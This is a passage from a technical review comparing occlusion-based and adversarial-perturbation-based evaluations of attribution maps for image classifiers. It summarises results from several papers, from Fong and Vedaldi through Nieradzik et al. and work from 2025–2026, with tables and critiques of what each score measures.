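In the linear example, a coarse mask has to cover positively and negatively weighted background pixels together, so their effects cancel. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of occlusion methods, describes the first three changes as ways "to prevent adversarial solutions". The method in a follow-up paper, *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), fixes the deleted area in advance and searches only among smooth masks.

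To check the result, Fong and Vedaldi blurred their masks further, turned them into simple on-off shapes, and applied them to 5,000 images with a flat colour, noise and blur. The class probability fell quickly with all three fills, which would be unlikely if the masks depended on fine patterns tuned to one fill. But smoothing the masks does not remove missingness bias. When Jain's team optimised masks on a 14 by 14 grid with a black fill, the results for a ResNet50 were no better than random.

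Fong and Vedaldi also ran their method on images altered by an adversarial attack. A separate classifier used the resulting masks to distinguish attacked images from clean ones with 93.6% accuracy. Applying the mask to an attacked image restored the original prediction 40.64% of the time. In those cases, occlusion disrupted the adversarial pattern but left enough of the object visible, as covering the perturbed background did in the linear example.

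### Small sets of pixels that keep the label

Occlusion can also test which pixels are enough to keep a prediction. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) started from a full CIFAR-10 image and repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal reduced the network's confidence least. They stopped when 5% of the image remained, about 51 of its 1,024 pixels, and filled the rest with the average colour.

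| ResNet18 trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 95.17% |
| Full images | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.76% |
| Full images | Random 5% of pixels | 10.08% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.96% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.27% |

Four people classified images reduced to 5% of their pixels and got 19.2% right on average. The networks were slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the full images. On ImageNet, another network needed about 9% of the pixels on average to reach 90% confidence, and these pixels often lay outside the object. For example, they traced the plate and the table in an image of a pizza, and included sky in an image of a traffic light.

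Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation and distinguish it from adversarial examples, because the remaining pixels keep their original values. They take the fourth row of the table as evidence that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns of the dataset. But the first network's prediction guided which pixels to keep in every image, including the test images, so the positions of those pixels could themselves reveal the label to the new network.

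The choice of which pixels to keep can itself reveal the correct class. In the digit experiment, a network still distinguished 0 from 1 with 99.5% accuracy when only two of 784 pixels were left. Those pixels were chosen using the correct label, and they were central for a 1 and off-centre for a 0. Accuracy fell to 78.7% when the rest of the image was filled with the darkest value instead of the average.

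The selected pixels were also largely specific to one network. A second ResNet18, trained on the same full images from different random starting weights, classified the first network's pixel subsets with only 25.8% accuracy. Many adversarial perturbations also fail to transfer between separately trained copies of a network. This suggests that searching for a small sufficient set of pixels can exploit the quirks of a single model, as those perturbations do.

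These subsets prove that a few pixels plus a particular fill are enough for a confident prediction, but the network may still use the other pixels when it classifies the full photograph, where several sets of pixels may each be sufficient. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) similarly argues that insertion scores show only that the restored pixels are sufficient under the chosen fill, masking method and step size. Carter's team also found small sufficient subsets that looked meaningless in an adversarially trained network, so resistance to tiny perturbations did not make its confident predictions depend on recognisable parts of the object.

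## Do adversarial changes fall on the regions whose removal matters?

A tester can map how much an adversarial perturbation changes each pixel in an image, then check whether occluding the most-changed pixels hurts the prediction. The test needs an attack that limits the L2 norm, which makes larger changes to pixels that the network's output is more sensitive to, whereas FGSM changes nearly all pixels equally. Even for a linear score, this map can differ from an occlusion map, which also depends on the values that replace the occluded pixels.

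### Reading a perturbation as an attribution map

Elliott, Law and Russell (2021), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, turned perturbations into attribution maps and scored them by deletion and insertion. For each photograph x, they searched for a perturbed version x′ that minimises

(margin of x′ − T)² + λ‖x′ − x‖² + λ′ · (total squared change in the network's inner layers)

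T is a target below zero (Elliott and his co-authors used −2), so the first term pushes the image past the point where the label flips. The second term keeps the change to the pixels small. The third term penalises perturbations that strongly alter what the inner layers compute, and they gave it a weight of 10,000, against 1 for the second. Without the third term, this is an ordinary L2 attack. To make a map, they squared the change at each pixel, averaged it over the three colour channels and, in some versions, blurred the result.

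The penalty follows from their view that plain attacks exploit changes that grow from layer to layer. Such perturbations strongly disturb the inner layers, so the penalty steers the search away from them. In their example pictures, the perturbation becomes more confined to the object as they penalise more layers, although people still cannot see it.

The comparison of the maps used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a VGG19 network. Deletion turned pixels mid-grey, and insertion restored the original pixels to a blurred copy of the photograph. The blur widths in the table are in pixels.

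| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain perturbation | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Plain perturbation, blurred (2.5) | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Penalised perturbation | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Penalised perturbation, blurred (2.5) | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Penalised perturbation, blurred (5) | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Difference between the image and a blurred copy | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Gradient | 0.19 | 0.51 |
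| RISE | 0.12 | 0.65 |

The plain perturbation has a better deletion score than RISE but the lowest insertion score in the comparison. Turning its top-ranked pixels grey hurts the prediction, but restoring them does little to recover it.

The low deletion score may come partly from how scattered the removed pixels are. An unblurred perturbation map is speckled, so deleting pixels in its order puts grey dots all over the picture, and these could disrupt the network wherever they fall. Blurring the map by 2.5 pixels hardly moves its peaks but makes the removed pixels form clumps. With this blur, the plain perturbation's deletion score rose from 0.10 to 0.15. It should have stayed about as low if the perturbation had found regions that the prediction needs.

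The image-difference map in the table, which marks fine detail without using the network, did better than the blurred plain perturbation on both scores. At the scale of small clumps, the plain perturbation was therefore no better than local detail at predicting which removals matter. Blurring also raised the penalised map's deletion score, from 0.07 to 0.11, so scatter had probably helped that map too. But the penalised map still did better than the image-difference map on both scores, which suggests that the penalty makes perturbations fall more often on pixels that matter under occlusion.

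Scatter can also explain part of the poor insertion score, since restoring isolated pixels to a blurred picture doesn't bring back its shapes. The comparison doesn't include a map that ranks pixels at random, which would show how much of each score comes from scatter alone.

The number of penalised layers also affects the deletion and insertion scores. In a trial on 500 images, penalising only the first layer gave 0.095 for deletion and 0.588 for insertion (with a blurred map), while penalising the first twelve layers gave 0.074 and 0.637.

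On a coarser scale, even plain perturbations tend to fall on the object. Elliott and colleagues blurred the maps heavily and checked whether the highest point lay on the named object, using a VGG16 network and photographs that may contain several objects. The table gives the success rates. Photographs count as harder if the object fills less than a quarter of the picture and an object from another class is also present.

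| Map | All photographs | Harder photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Always the centre of the image | 69.6% | 42.4% |
| Plain perturbation | 81.2% | 62.9% |
| Penalised perturbation | 85.1% | 69.0% |
| RISE | 86.7% | 75.4% |

In another test, they drew a box around the largest marked area and counted an error when that box overlapped too little with the object's true box. With the best threshold for each method, the plain perturbation had an error rate of 46% and RISE 48%. The penalised version did better, at 43%, but they had also used half of the 2,000 test photographs to choose which layers to penalise.

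These location tests measure agreement with human annotations, but a network may depend on the background. They do show that the plain perturbation, averaged over wide areas, tends to fall more on the object than on the background, even though its fine detail predicts the effect of removal poorly.

### Perturbation size, patch by patch

*Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) makes a more direct comparison, using a ranking based on removal. Its method, MoXI, divides the image into 196 patches and removes them one at a time from the input to a small vision transformer. At each step it removes the patch whose removal lowers the class score most, given the patches already gone. The ranking can therefore reflect that a boat's sail matters once the hull is gone, which covering each region separately would miss.

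On 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the transformer had classified correctly, dropping 10% of the patches in this order cut accuracy to 16%. Accuracy fell only to about 79% when the order came from attention rollout, an attribution method that scores patches without removing any. Attention rollout combines the transformer's attention weights across all layers. These weights set how strongly each patch draws on the others.

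In an appendix, Sumiyasu and his co-authors left every patch in place and added an adversarial perturbation, made using PGD with an L2 limit of 1.0, to the patches in the same two orders. This time, attention rollout's order lowered accuracy slightly faster than MoXI's. To find out why, they measured the perturbation's L2 norm within each patch. Patches that attention rollout ranked higher generally had larger changes. In MoXI's order, the first and last patches both had larger changes than those in the middle. The results appear only as plots, with no correlation coefficient, so it is hard to judge how closely the size of the changes matched either order.

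The patches whose removal hurt classification most received more of the perturbation than the average patch, but so did the patches whose removal hurt it least. Sumiyasu and colleagues suggest that attention rollout reflects the internal computation that an attack exploits, whereas MoXI uses only the model's outputs.

Another possible reason is that the effect of removal has a sign and perturbation size doesn't. Suppose a linear score depends on three patches that contribute +3, 0 and −3. Ranking by removal keeps that order, because dropping the third patch raises the score. But if contributions of larger magnitude usually come from larger weights, an L2 attack changes the first and third patches most, weakening the evidence for the class and strengthening the evidence against it. Perturbation size would then be high at both ends of the ranking, as it was in the experiment. If this is the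 cause, ranking patches by the absolute effect of removal should improve the match. The end of MoXI's order could also be unreliable because by then the network receives only a few patches and has usually changed its prediction long before.

When the researchers instead added strong Gaussian noise or fog to the patches, neither of which is optimised against the network, MoXI's order again lowered accuracy fastest. The removal ranking therefore carried over to other large changes, but less well to a small change computed from the network's gradients.

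### Undoing a flip

A small change to a heavily weighted pixel can affect the classifier's output more than a large change elsewhere, so the size of a perturbation at a pixel does not measure its effect. To measure the effect, a tester can restore some of the original pixels in an adversarial image and see whether the correct label returns.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Robusta*, did this with handwritten digits and a network with a single hidden layer. They computed the adversarial images against one network and tested them on another trained the same way. To decide which pixels to restore, they ranked the 784 positions by integrated gradients along the line from the clean image to the adversarial one, averaged over all images. Integrated gradients estimate how much of the change in the output each position accounts for.

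Restoring the 40 top-ranked positions, about 5% of the image, corrected the classifier's labels for roughly 90% of the adversarial images. Restoring 40 random positions corrected about 50%, and restoring the lowest-ranked positions corrected none. The harmful part of the perturbation was therefore concentrated in a small part of the image. In a linear model with equal weights and equal changes, any 40 pixels would account for the same 5% of the drop in the margin.

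The 50% for random positions suggests that many of these images had only just crossed the decision boundary. If restoring a random 5% of the pixels undoes roughly 5% of the drop, it can correct the classification only when an image's margin is slightly below zero. Undoing an attack that pushed images further past the boundary might require restoring many more pixels, so the figure of 40 depends on the attack as well as the network.

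This result is weaker evidence about occlusion than it may seem. Wang and colleagues ranked the positions by their part in the attack, so it isn't surprising that restoring the top ones undid it. To compare the two tests, they would have needed to rank pixels by how much covering them in the clean image lowers the score, then restore pixels in the adversarial image in that order. If restoring about 40 pixels still undid the attack, the attack would have depended mainly on pixels that matter under occlusion.

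A tester can also cover parts of an adversarial image without knowing the original. In *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, But Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable* (November 2025), Li, Xu and colleagues moved a small dark square over CIFAR-10 images and recorded the class probabilities at each position. In their illustrated example, a clean image kept its label wherever the square was, while the predictions for its adversarial version changed with the square's position. They compared 1,800 clean images with 1,800 adversarial ones from nine attacks and concluded that adversarial images are more sensitive to occlusion.

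Their measure does not quite support this. They calculated the entropy of the class probabilities for each position of the square, then averaged over positions. Entropy is low when the network is confident in one class and high when it is undecided. A prediction of 99% for one class and 1% for another has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for a tie between two classes. They didn't subtract the entropy of the uncovered image, so an adversarial image with a near tie between two classes would get a high value even if covering parts of it didn't change the probabilities.

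The differences between attacks fit this explanation. DeepFool stops soon after the label flips, which leaves the two leading classes close together. PGD continues to raise the loss, so it often produces a confident wrong answer. With a square of 7 by 7 pixels, and a threshold chosen separately for each attack, entropy distinguished adversarial from clean images with the following accuracy (guessing would score 50%):

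| Attack | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepFool | 90% |
| FGSM | 85.5% |
| PGD | 76% |
| BIM, a repeated form of FGSM | 62.5% |

Images from PGD, BIM and two related attacks had an entropy distribution much like that of clean images. Detection also got worse for every attack when the team swapped a ResNet18 with 96% accuracy for one with 80.8%. They attribute this to the weaker network's lower confidence on clean images, which makes the entropies of clean and adversarial images overlap.

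The study shows most clearly that a good classifier usually stays confident when a square covers 5% of a clean image. The team did not compare the position of the square with that of the perturbation, so the study doesn't show whether attacks exploit the regions that matter in the clean image. Covering a perturbed background can restore the original label even when the background contributed nothing to that label, as happened in the linear example.

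Attacked images can also be used to test explanation methods. In *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations*, Hoedt, Praher and colleagues (2022) perturbed inputs to audio and image classifiers and checked whether explanation methods identified the changes that had altered the prediction. They report that the methods often missed the relevant regions. One experiment in their published code confines the attack on an AlexNet to part of the image and tests whether LIME can find that part.

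LIME works by occlusion, so when it misses the region that caused a flip, the reason may be that the two tests disagree, not that LIME is inaccurate. Suppose an attack changes only the pixels of a boat and weakens the evidence for "boat" until the classifier predicts "kite". Restoring those pixels changes the prediction back to "boat", which proves that the change to them caused the flip. Covering them with grey may remove the remaining evidence for "boat", so the prediction stays "kite" and the region appears not to matter. If the attack had added kite-like patterns to the sky, covering the sky would have removed them, and LIME would have been more likely to find the cause.

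### Sensitivity where there is nothing to remove

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) trained networks that were sensitive to a region they didn't rely on, as in the hypothetical example of the empty sky behind a boat. Each image in their BlockMNIST dataset stacks two blocks. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other contains a fixed square pattern that carries no information. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or bottom block.

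The trained networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly. Blacking out the square pattern left almost every prediction unchanged, so the pattern doesn't matter by the occlusion test. But in ordinarily trained networks, the input gradient was large on both the digit and the pattern, so small changes to the pattern could also move the score. In adversarially trained networks, the gradient was large only on the digit.

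Shah and co-authors call the ordinary networks' behaviour feature leakage. The digit can appear in either block, so the network has to respond to digit strokes in both, and it stays sensitive to them even in a block that contains no digit. To test this explanation, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always in the top block. The gradients of ordinary networks then highlighted the digit and little of the pattern below it.

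They also built a version with only ten numbers per input, which is small enough to work through by hand. One of the first five numbers is +1 or −1, and its sign is the label. All the others are 0. A linear model can classify these inputs perfectly by adding up the first five numbers. Suppose the first number is +1, so the score is 1:

- The gradient is 1 at each of the first five positions. Lowering any one of them by slightly more than 1 flips the label, so by the adversarial test all five are equally sensitive.
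- Setting the first number to 0 removes the whole score. Setting any of the next four to 0 changes nothing, because they are 0 already.

Shah and colleagues prove that, in the limit of a very wide hidden layer, a network with the largest possible margin can have equally large gradients at every position where the signal could appear, and zero gradients elsewhere. The ordinary networks they trained on the ten-number inputs showed the same pattern, although a network with a hidden layer could in principle respond only to the position that holds the signal.

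After adversarial training with an L-infinity limit of 0.35, the gradient was large only at the position with the signal. A network could achieve that, for example, by ignoring every input value between −0.35 and 0.35. Small changes to an empty position would then have no effect, while a full +1 or −1 would still affect the output. In this task, adversarial training makes the tests agree because it removes sensitivity at positions that hold no evidence.

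For ordinary images, no one knows in advance which pixels matter, so Shah's team adapted ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test. Their version, DiffROAR, has three steps:

1. Rank each image's pixels by the size of the input gradient.
2. Make two altered collections, one that keeps only the top-ranked fraction of the pixels and one that keeps only the same fraction from the bottom. All other pixels become zero.
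3. Train a new network on each collection and subtract the second network's test accuracy from the first's.

A positive result means pixels with large gradients carry more information about the class than pixels with small gradients. A random ranking would give zero on average.

For ordinary ResNets, the pixels to which the network was most sensitive were less useful for naming the class than those to which it was least sensitive. This held on both CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever the retrained networks saw less than 40% of the pixels. For simpler networks without convolutions, ranking pixels by gradient did better than ranking them at random on photographs of house numbers, but no better on pictures of clothing. For adversarially trained networks, the most sensitive pixels were more useful than the least sensitive ones on all four collections and at every fraction below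 100%, and the difference grew with the epsilon used in training.

Like ROAR, DiffROAR tests retrained networks, not the original one. The researchers also ran the comparison without retraining, which is closer to an ordinary occlusion test. They got similar results, although these were less consistent across architectures when few pixels remained. In the BlockMNIST experiment, they blacked out the irrelevant block and tested the original network, so retraining was not an issue.

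An earlier study of skin lesions gives much weaker support for the idea that adversarial training makes the two tests agree more. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet18 networks on 2,400 photographs in three diagnostic classes, with and without adversarial training. They judged by eye whether the attribution maps highlighted the lesion and not the surrounding skin. Gradient maps became sharper and more concentrated on the lesion as the training epsilon rose to about 4 in the L2 norm, but noisier at 9.

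Occlusion maps did not improve in step with the gradient maps. With a 50 by 50 pixel patch, they were uninformative for the ordinary network and for networks trained with an epsilon of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5. Only an epsilon of 4.5 produced maps that located the lesion well in every example, and even those maps are correct only if the network bases its diagnosis on the lesion. Margeloiu and colleagues did not measure how closely the gradient and occlusion maps agreed. They also found that gradient maps differed noticeably between networks trained identically except for the random seed. If occlusion maps vary as much, one good result among five values of epsilon could be due to chance.

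## Do the two tests rank explanation methods alike?

Small perturbations and occlusion could rank attribution methods similarly even if they pick out different pixels. Three papers published between 2020 and 2024 scored the same methods with both tests. The two rankings are fairly similar for handwritten digits but only weakly related for photographs. Both results depend heavily on which methods are compared and on the fill value, which replaces the occluded pixels.

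None of the three papers reports how well the two rankings match, so the Spearman correlations here are calculated from their published average scores. The correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With only nine methods, unrelated rankings would give a value above 0.7 or below −0.7 about one time in 20, so small differences between correlations mean little.

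### Attacking only the top-ranked pixels

In 2020, Hsieh and colleagues scored maps by region-restricted robustness, the size of the smallest perturbation that flips the label when only certain pixels may change. They let the attacker change the 5% of pixels that a map ranked highest, then the top 10%, and so on up to 45%. The score was the area under the curve of perturbation size against the share of pixels, and a smaller area was better. In a second version, the top-ranked pixels stayed fixed and the attacker changed the rest, so a larger area was better. They used PGD with an L2 norm and averaged over 100 images per dataset.

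The team compared nine maps. Expected gradients average integrated gradients over several starting images, SHAP estimates Shapley values, and leave-one-out occludes one feature at a time. The counterfactual map marks the pixels that differ between the image and a similar one with another label. Greedy-AS, their own method, builds a set of pixels chosen to do well on the adversarial score. For the deletion test, they replaced pixels with random noise. Lower scores are better in every column of the table, but the columns have different scales.

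| Map | Digits, adversarial | Digits, deletion | ImageNet, adversarial | ImageNet, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 82.8 | 94.2 | 44.0 | 219.5 |
| Expected gradients | 91.1 | 113.2 | 48.8 | 244.9 |
| Gradient | 91.7 | 153.6 | 45.5 | 276.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.0 | 150.9 | 46.3 | 256.5 |
| SHAP | 101.5 | 213.3 | 60.0 | 143.3 |
| Counterfactual | 102.8 | 137.7 | 46.1 | 281.1 |
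| Leave-one-out | 104.4 | 274.8 | 58.5 | 290.1 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's masks | 176.6 | 587.1 | 158.0 | 615.1 |
| Random ranking | 193.8 | 312.1 | 56.1 | 314.8 |

The correlation between the two rankings is 0.87 for digits and 0.37 for ImageNet. Part of this agreement comes from Greedy-AS, which was designed for one of the scores, and the random ranking, which should do badly on both. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.75 and 0.14. The second version of the adversarial score, which attacks the low-ranked pixels, matches insertion more closely, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.63 over all nine maps.

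Some positions in the ImageNet ranking could easily change with another sample of images. Hsieh's team found no statistically significant difference between Greedy-AS and the plain gradient on either ImageNet score in the table. Even though leave-one-out is itself an occlusion test, an attacker confined to its top-ranked pixels on ImageNet needed slightly larger perturbations than one confined to random pixels.

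SHAP accounts for much of the disagreement on ImageNet. It has the best deletion score but ranks eighth on the adversarial score, behind the random ranking. Without SHAP, the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.76. Hsieh's team suspect that SHAP's deletion score comes from adversarial artefacts, pixels that are vulnerable to perturbation but carry no meaning. They point out that SHAP's ImageNet maps look noisy and that earlier work found that deletion favours such artefacts. SHAP's insertion score was also slightly worse than random, so restoring its top pixels did little to bring back the prediction.

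SHAP's good deletion score may come from finding pixels where large changes are unusually disruptive but small ones are not. SHAP replaces many pixels at once, so it could find such effects where a gradient would miss them. If it had found pixels that are vulnerable to small perturbations, its adversarial score should have been good too. The scatter of the removed pixels doesn't fully explain the deletion score either, since a random ranking is just as scattered and scored much worse.

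### How much depends on the fill

Hsieh and co-authors repeated the deletion test with five constant fills. The adversarial scores don't depend on the fill, but their correlation with the deletion scores changes considerably from one fill to another.

| Fill used for deletion | Digits | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| 0 (black) | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
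| 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| 1 (white) | 0.62 | 0.25 |

For digits, a black fill gives by far the lowest correlation. These images show white strokes on black, so blacking out the background changes nothing, while an attacker can add strokes there. Greedy-AS highlights parts of the background where a stroke would change the digit, such as the upper left of a 7, where it would make the 7 look like a 9. When the fill changes from noise to black, Greedy-AS drops from first to sixth place on deletion, and the counterfactual map drops from third to last.

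On digits, the deletion rankings for noise and black fills have a correlation of exactly zero. Two occlusion tests can therefore disagree with each other more than either disagrees with the adversarial test. On ImageNet, the ranking for noise correlates with the ranking for each constant fill at between 0.72 and 0.82, so the choice of fill can't explain most of the disagreement there.

Hsieh's group expected the adversarial and occlusion scores to be related. They argue that an adversarial perturbation is the worst case of any change, so a prediction that survives it should also survive replacing the same pixels with a fill. But the perturbation is the worst case only among changes of the same size or smaller, and occlusion usually makes a much larger change. The group calls the link rough, and the ImageNet correlations suggest it is weak for photographs.

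### A second comparison

Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, applied both scores to nine methods on digits and eleven on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Greedy-AS had the best adversarial score on all three datasets but did poorly on deletion, where it came last on digits. It strongly affects the correlations:

| Dataset | All methods | Without Greedy-AS |
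|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet | 0.11 | 0.33 |

As in the 2020 results, the rankings match much better for digits than for ImageNet. Fel and colleagues say Greedy-AS has a high adversarial score because both the method and the score use PGD. If PGD cannot flip the label by changing a set of pixels, that set counts as robust, although a better attack might succeed. In Hsieh's experiments, also with a random fill, Greedy-AS came first and second on deletion. Fel's team used different networks and ranked the cells of a 12 by 12 grid, so it is hard to tell which difference reversed the result.

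Fel's own method, EVA, measures how much holding a group of pixels fixed limits the strongest perturbation of the rest. It uses guaranteed bounds from a verifier instead of an attack, although on ImageNet it estimates some of them by sampling. EVA had the best deletion score on digits and CIFAR-10 and the second-best adversarial score on all three datasets. A map computed from small perturbations can therefore do well on both tests.

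*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) proves that, if an image has only one smallest adversarial perturbation, EVA's top-ranked set of pixels gets the best possible Hsieh score for its size once it includes every pixel that the perturbation changes. An ordinary L2 perturbation usually changes nearly the whole image, so the proof has little bearing on the top 5% or 10% of pixels.

In *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also built maps from attacks, but judged them only by insertion and deletion. They used attacks designed to transfer between networks and summed the gradients along each attack's path away from the image. Across five ImageNet models, their method outperformed other attribution methods by an average of 32.62%. Gradients collected along an attack can therefore help predict the effects of occlusion, even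 when the perturbation that flips the label predicts them poorly.

### Undoing a change of one brightness level

In November 2024, Nieradzik and colleagues proposed a score that follows the steps of insertion but uses a tiny perturbation. They use FGSM to move every colour value up or down by 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. They then undo the change a few pixels at a time, starting with those the map ranks highest. As with insertion, a larger area under the probability curve is better.

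The comparison covered 14 attribution methods and two baselines, a random map and an edge detector that ignores the network. Three image collections (ImageNet, pets and chest X-rays) and five convolutional networks gave 15 combinations. A reliable score should put the random map last and the edge map second to last. Kendall's tau measures consistency as the share of method pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The bottom row of the table gives the Spearman correlation with the 1/255 score over the 14 attribution methods.

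| | 1/255 score | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion from blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map last | 15 of 15 | 2 | 11 | 12 |
| Edge map second to last | 15 of 15 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Average Kendall's tau between combinations | 0.466 | 0.236 | 0.353 | 0.432 |
| Steps that move the probability in the expected direction | 96.7% | 64.8% | 67.1% | 65.4% |
| Correlation with the 1/255 score | – | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

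The 1/255 score passes both baseline checks every time, but its ranking of the real methods has little in common with any of the occlusion rankings. The correlations between rankings come from scores averaged over very different datasets and networks. For deletion, 13 of the 14 methods have averages between 0.27 and 0.34, while a single method's score typically varies by 0.15 or more between combinations of dataset and network. A random map has a better average deletion score than eight of the 14 methods.

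The occlusion scores also rank methods differently from one another. Deletion and insertion have a correlation of −0.42, so methods that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. The deletion ranking is closer to the adversarial ranking than to either insertion ranking. A low correlation between an adversarial score and one occlusion score is therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of test differ in general.

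### Scores that favour gradients

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, came first on the 1/255 score with 0.562, followed by the plain gradient with 0.544. The next best method scored 0.496. The mathematics of the score largely explains this order. For a small epsilon, undoing FGSM's change at pixel i lowers the loss by about

epsilon · |gradient of the loss at i|

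Restoring pixels in order of gradient size therefore brings the class probability back fastest, and a gradient map wins almost by construction. (SmoothGrad may do slightly better because the gradient changes a little between the perturbed image and the original, and an average over nearby images allows for that.)

In the linear example of an object on a background, all 10,000 weights have the same magnitude, so restoring any pixel recovers the same amount of the linear score. Every ranking of the pixels therefore gives the same curve. A map that marks exactly the object does no better than a random one, even though only the object matters in the occlusion test.

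Removing SmoothGrad and the plain gradient raises the 1/255 score's correlation with insertion (from 0.28 to 0.62) and with insertion from blur (from 0.09 to 0.66), but lowers its correlation with deletion to −0.02. So most of the disagreement with insertion comes from these two methods, which rank high on the adversarial score.

Hsieh's score has a similar bias. By the L2 formula, the best set of a given size for a linear model consists of the pixels with the largest weights, which are also the pixels that the plain gradient ranks highest. Hsieh's team were somewhat surprised by how well the plain gradient did and suggested that it benefits from not assuming a fill, but the formula explains the result more directly.

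Occlusion scores also favour explanation methods that resemble occlusion. In Hsieh's experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients, both computed with a black baseline, did much better on deletion when its fill was black or nearly black. Part of the disagreement between the rankings therefore reflects whether a method measures small or large changes, much more than how well it measures them.

A bias towards gradients is a problem only if gradients don't measure what the user wants to know. Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, note that gradients can become small at important features, as in the saturated example earlier. A map that ranks those features low would then score better on the 1/255 test. But for piecewise linear models, they argue for a local measure, in which the attribution reflects the weights that apply to the current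 image. They show that a path starting from a black image can give the larger attribution to an input with the smaller current weight.

Nieradzik and co-authors defend their score by arguing that its test images stay close to real ones, so the results are less likely to reflect the network's reaction to strange inputs. They also cite the baseline checks, the consistency across datasets and networks, and the smooth, steadily rising curves. When they replaced FGSM with PGD, the ranking of the methods did not change.

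The first argument is the strongest, because it addresses a known weakness of occlusion. The others would also hold for a score that measured only how closely a map follows the gradient. Such a score would rank a random map and an edge detector last, since neither uses the network. Its curve would rise steadily, because to a first approximation undoing any part of the attack can only help. It would also favour gradient maps on every dataset, so its consistency would not show that its ranking was correct.

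The baselines may also inflate the consistency figure. The 16 maps form 120 pairs, and 29 of them include at least one baseline. The 1/255 score puts those 29 in the same order every time. If the published tau of 0.466 covers all 16 maps, as the paper's description suggests, the tau for the 14 real methods is about 0.30.

Another test compared four noise levels for SmoothGrad. The lowest, 0.01, ranked first on the 1/255 adversarial score and also gave the clearest map in the team's example. Deletion ranked the highest level, 0.5, first, although its map showed a grid-like artefact. This counts against deletion, but the lowest noise level also gives the map closest to the plain gradient, so it would probably have ranked first on the adversarial score anyway.

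However, the score measures more than similarity to the gradient. GradCAM++ and ReciproCAM, which produce coarse maps from a network's later layers, were the best methods on average after the two gradient maps. Nieradzik's team recommend these two methods when SmoothGrad's maps are too noisy.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have mostly tried to repair occlusion scores or explain why scores disagree. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, found that SmoothGrad came first on convolutional networks under ordinary occlusion, where they deleted pixels, blurred them or replaced them with the average colour. SmoothGrad also came first under Nieradzik's adversarial score.

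SmoothGrad no longer came first when Cohen's team filled the top-ranked regions with realistic content. They used an image generator to paint the classifier's second most likely class into those regions, and counted a success only if the label changed to that class. GradCAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method, came first instead. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad had done well because its maps are scattered, so removing the marked pixels produces strange images. If so, its first place under simple fills is weak evidence that the two tests agree.

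Their procedure also favours coarse maps. The generator handles isolated pixels badly, so they reduced every map to patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which removes the fine detail in a SmoothGrad map. Like a targeted attack, the procedure adds evidence for another class, so it may give a high score to a map that marks places where that class would fit, even if those places contributed little to the original label.

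In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that Hsieh's score is biased towards Greedy-AS, which optimises that score, and that tests of attribution methods should not depend on how robust the network is. In a linear model, a larger margin raises Hsieh's score for every map of an image by the same factor, so the maps' ranking for that image stays the same. But the published scores are averages over many images, so images with larger margins count more. Dividing each image's scores by the size of its smallest whole-image adversarial perturbation would reduce this effect.

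Insertion and deletion remain in common use. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) scores each map by its insertion area minus its deletion area, and alters the pixels in two ways because the result depends on the method. It also mentions an alternative measure based on the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Other scores have weaknesses too. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) shows that naive maps can do well at once on two popular measures, one that rewards marking few pixels and one that rewards preserving the class probability.

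Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such disagreements need not be measurement errors. A map has no fixed interpretation. A user may take it to mean that the prediction depends on the marked pixels, that those pixels are enough to support the prediction, or that the map's values predict how far the model's score will change. Each interpretation calls for a different test. They prove that each of three common faithfulness scores can reverse another's ranking of the same two explanations, and conclude that the choice of score should be justified by how people will use the explanation.

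Their formal framework covers only scores whose test images are chosen without using the model's outputs. This includes insertion and similar removal tests but excludes both adversarial scores, which involve searching for the most harmful change. The argument still applies to adversarial scores, though. A doctor who wants to know whether a diagnosis would stay the same without a marked region of a scan needs an occlusion score with a suitable fill, while an engineer looking for pixels where a small change could alter the diagnosis needs an adversarial score.

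## Does robustness to one test bring robustness to the other?

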